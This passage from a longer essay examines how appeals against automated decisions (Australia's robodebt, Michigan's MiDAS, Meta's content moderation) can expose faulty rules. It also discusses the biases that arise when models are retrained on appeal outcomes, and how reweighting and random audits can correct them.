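The officials who ran Australia's robodebt scheme corrected individual debts but kept the rule that produced them. Justin Greggery, who was senior counsel assisting the royal commission (the public inquiry into the scheme), explains the rule in *Justice for Robodebt* (2023). An automated system compared the earnings employers had reported to the tax office with what people had told the welfare agency. If someone did not explain a difference, the system spread the earnings evenly over the fortnights in the period.

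The law, however, based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. If the system averaged the earnings over the year, it would calculate an income of A$500 for every fortnight and could demand repayment of benefits the student had been entitled to.

On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He told the Department of Human Services to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records, which it had the legal power to obtain. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, Carney ruled against the practice four more times that year. The royal commission found 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied with debts calculated by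 averaging, and 114 in which it accepted the method. None of those 114 decisions considered the relevant law.

These rulings changed little outside their own cases. A department lawyer examined the March ruling and found no legal error, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The department did not appeal, which suggests it expected to lose. An appeal would also have moved the case to a level of the tribunal that published its findings. First-level hearings were private and their decisions were not published, so other people with robodebts could not cite them. The department did not tell tribunal members about these decisions either. It justified carrying on partly by pointing out that members disagreed about averaging.

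The department also had no system for studying rulings together or raising important ones with senior officials. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the royal commission that she had never read the March ruling. But she had a summary of the averaging cases and sent it to the department's chief lawyer, Annette Musolino. If the department had classified rulings by cause, senior staff could more easily have found the few that challenged a rule.

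Some officials asked whether the rule was legal. In 2018 Musolino told the department's new head, Renée Leon, about a critical ruling by Carney, and Leon asked whether the department had made an error. Musolino said it had not, because it had relied on the information available at the time. That August, a law firm gave the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, draft advice that averaging was not permissible. The department never had the advice finalised and did not act on it. It also dropped an appeal against another tribunal ruling. An internal memo had noted that the appeal would make the question of legality public.

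This resembles the behaviour Argyris and Schön described. Officials could accept that one calculation was wrong, but admitting the method was illegal would have undermined a programme ministers had publicly defended.

The challenge that ended the scheme began in early 2019, when Masterton, a former university student, took the government to the Federal Court. The department recalculated her debt, reduced it to about A$700 and then cancelled it. The two sides then argued about whether her case still had any practical purpose. Cancelling her debt might have let the government avoid a ruling that applied to everyone. But a second person, Amato, had brought a similar case, and the department could not recalculate her debt to zero. The Solicitor-General advised that the scheme was unlawful, and the government conceded shortly before the hearing. By then the scheme had affected almost 400,000 people.

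The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the welfare agencies identify tribunal decisions with wider legal or policy implications and bring them to senior officials. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions. The government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle.

Publication matters because it does not depend on the agency's willingness to criticise itself. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four agencies that accounted for almost 96% of the tribunal's new cases. None had a public plan for learning from the tribunal's decisions, although two had internal ones. The ombudsman recommended quarterly reports to senior managers on overturn rates and common themes, with settlements included. If an agency studies only final rulings, it could miss a bad rule by settling every case that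 could expose it.

In October 2024 the Department of Social Services announced that it would review another set of debts using its own interpretation of the law, which a tribunal ruling had cast doubt on two months earlier. A department may disagree with a tribunal, but it should then ask a court to settle the question. The judge in the robodebt class action had said that the government could have avoided much of the harm by following the tribunal's rulings or appealing them.

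### Michigan reopens cases nobody appealed

Michigan's unemployment agency eventually looked for mistakes in the cases of people who had not appealed. Its computer system, MiDAS, had accused people of benefit fraud. Associated Press (2017) reports that the accused faced penalties, wage deductions and the loss of tax refunds.

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) describes the final review, which covered October 2013 to August 2015. The unemployment agency reopened 62,784 cases in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed.

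| How the agency had decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% |

The agency began refunding $20.8 million. Another 4,955 fraud cases from the same period had gone through appeals, so if the agency had looked only at appeals, about 93% of the penalties would have stayed in place without review.

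A widely quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that this review found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases. The final review is a better measure of the whole programme because it includes the remaining cases and those that investigators had handled.

Most people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat, and fraud requires intent. In other cases, employers had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later discovered that people had not earned those wages in the weeks when they claimed benefits. Robodebt's error was similar, because both agencies misjudged when people had earned their money.

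Adding a human was not enough to prevent wrong decisions, since 44% of the cases referred to an investigator were reversed. An investigator can repeat the computer's mistake by treating a mismatch between two records as evidence of dishonesty.

The agency had an earlier warning from cases that were waiting for a hearing. FOX 17 (2015) reported that the agency had taken back 8,500 flagged cases from the state's hearing system, where judges had a backlog. Staff had reviewed 7,328 of them and confirmed fraud in 582, or about 8%. The agency did not finish reviewing the unappealed cases until almost two years later.

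Michigan stopped letting the computer issue unemployment fraud findings and had employees investigate and decide instead, according to FOX 17's *Michigan reviews, overturns more unemployment fraud cases* (2017). Political pressure contributed to this change, and challenges by individuals may have too. The agency thanked Congressman Sander Levin and the state legislature for drawing attention to the problems.

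### Two appeals that changed Meta's systems

The influence of appeals is easier to trace at Meta. In October 2020, Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's post about breast cancer symptoms because its photographs showed women's nipples, although the platform's rules allowed such images for raising awareness of health problems. After the user took the case to the Oversight Board, Meta restored the post and argued that the board had nothing left to decide.

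The board ruled anyway, in *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* (2021), and recommended that Meta improve how its software recognises text in images and regularly audit a random sample of automated removals. Meta later improved the software's ability to recognise posts about breast cancer. The board reports that over 30 days in early 2023, the changes helped send thousands of posts to human reviewers that would otherwise have been removed automatically.

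In *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), upheld appeals were slow to change the system. Meta had added a cartoon criticising police violence to a bank of banned images, and its software removed posts that matched it. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until one case reached the Oversight Board. Until then, reviewers restored posts one at a time while the software removed more. The board recommended that Meta reassess any image in the bank that attracts many successful appeals.

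The board was able to change these systems because it could examine a practice after Meta had corrected the individual post. But it hears very few cases, so Meta cannot rely on it to find every fault. Meta would have found the mistake with the cartoon much sooner if it had counted successful appeals for each image.

### Retraining a model on appeal outcomes

A deployer can try to automate the whole process by adding appeal results to the model's training data. Each reversal supplies a corrected example, so the model should make fewer similar mistakes. But if the deployer assumes that people who don't appeal agree with the decision, it will label many wrongful rejections as correct. In the earlier example of 10,000 rejections, 760 of the 1,000 wrongful ones would be labelled correct, 700 because nobody appealed and 60 because reviewers wrongly upheld the rejection.

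Leaving out everyone who didn't appeal creates a different distortion. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 400 people because it misread their payslips and 600 because they recently moved to the country and have no local credit history. Half of the first group and 5% of the second appeal, and every appeal succeeds. The lender then has 200 corrected examples of payslip errors and 30 of credit history errors. Misread payslips account for 40% of the errors but 87% of the corrected examples, so retraining may do little for the newcomers.

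Borrowers don't appeal against wrongful approvals, so the new training examples from upheld appeals all push the model towards approval. If the lender keeps retraining on them, it may approve more and more people who cannot repay. Records of defaults can counteract this, but they arrive months or years later.

A model retrained on appeal results can also learn the reviewers' prejudices. If reviewers readily believe a salaried employee's payslip but doubt a self-employed person's invoices, the model's refusals of self-employed people will look correct. If reviewers just follow the original score, the model learns from its own decisions as though somebody had independently checked them.

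People may adapt too. If the delivery app learns from appeals that it should excuse missed deliveries whenever the phone has no signal, some couriers may start switching their phones off. The new rule could have worked well on past cases because nobody yet had a reason to exploit it.

### Making the feedback safer

*Reweighting* can correct for differences in who appeals. Each example counts in inverse proportion to its chance of entering the data:

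weight = 1 / probability that the case is reviewed

In the lending example, each payslip case has a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2 and each credit-history case a weight of 1 / 0.05 = 20. The weighted totals are 400 and 600, which match the true numbers of errors. The lender cannot calculate these weights from appeals alone because it doesn't know how many wrongly refused people didn't appeal, but it can estimate that number with a random audit. Reweighting magnifies mistakes, since one wrongly decided credit-history appeal would count as 20. It also cannot help a group in which nobody appeals.

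*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) supports the general idea with a study of a model that decides where to send patrols and then learns from the crimes they find. The model could keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rates were. In simulations, adjusting the data for how often police visited each area prevented this. With appeals, people choose whether to file, so the chance that a case enters the data is harder to estimate than the chance that a patrol visits an area.

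It is safer to use appeals to find faults and random samples to measure how common they are. The 30 appeals that newcomers won against the lender are enough to suggest that it has a problem with missing credit histories. It can then audit a random sample of refusals and approvals, with extra cases from newcomers, and use the results to retrain or test the model. The extra cases need lower weights so that newcomers don't count for more than their true share. Reviewers should decide the sampled cases without seeing the model's answers.

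The lender could test whether the feedback works by introducing a repair in a random half of its branches and comparing error rates in random samples from both halves a few months later. The overturn rate would be a poor measure because it also depends on who appeals. The comparison should include wrongful approvals, and the lender should repeat it later in case applicants adapt.

A person should approve any change to a rule, even if software proposed it. Retraining might produce a proposed rule that approves newcomers with no credit history if they have a steady income, which would change lending policy as well as correct a technical fault. The person who approves the change should see which appeals prompted it, who would gain or lose, and how the new version performed on the random sample. The lender should also keep the old version so it can switch back if the change makes things worse.
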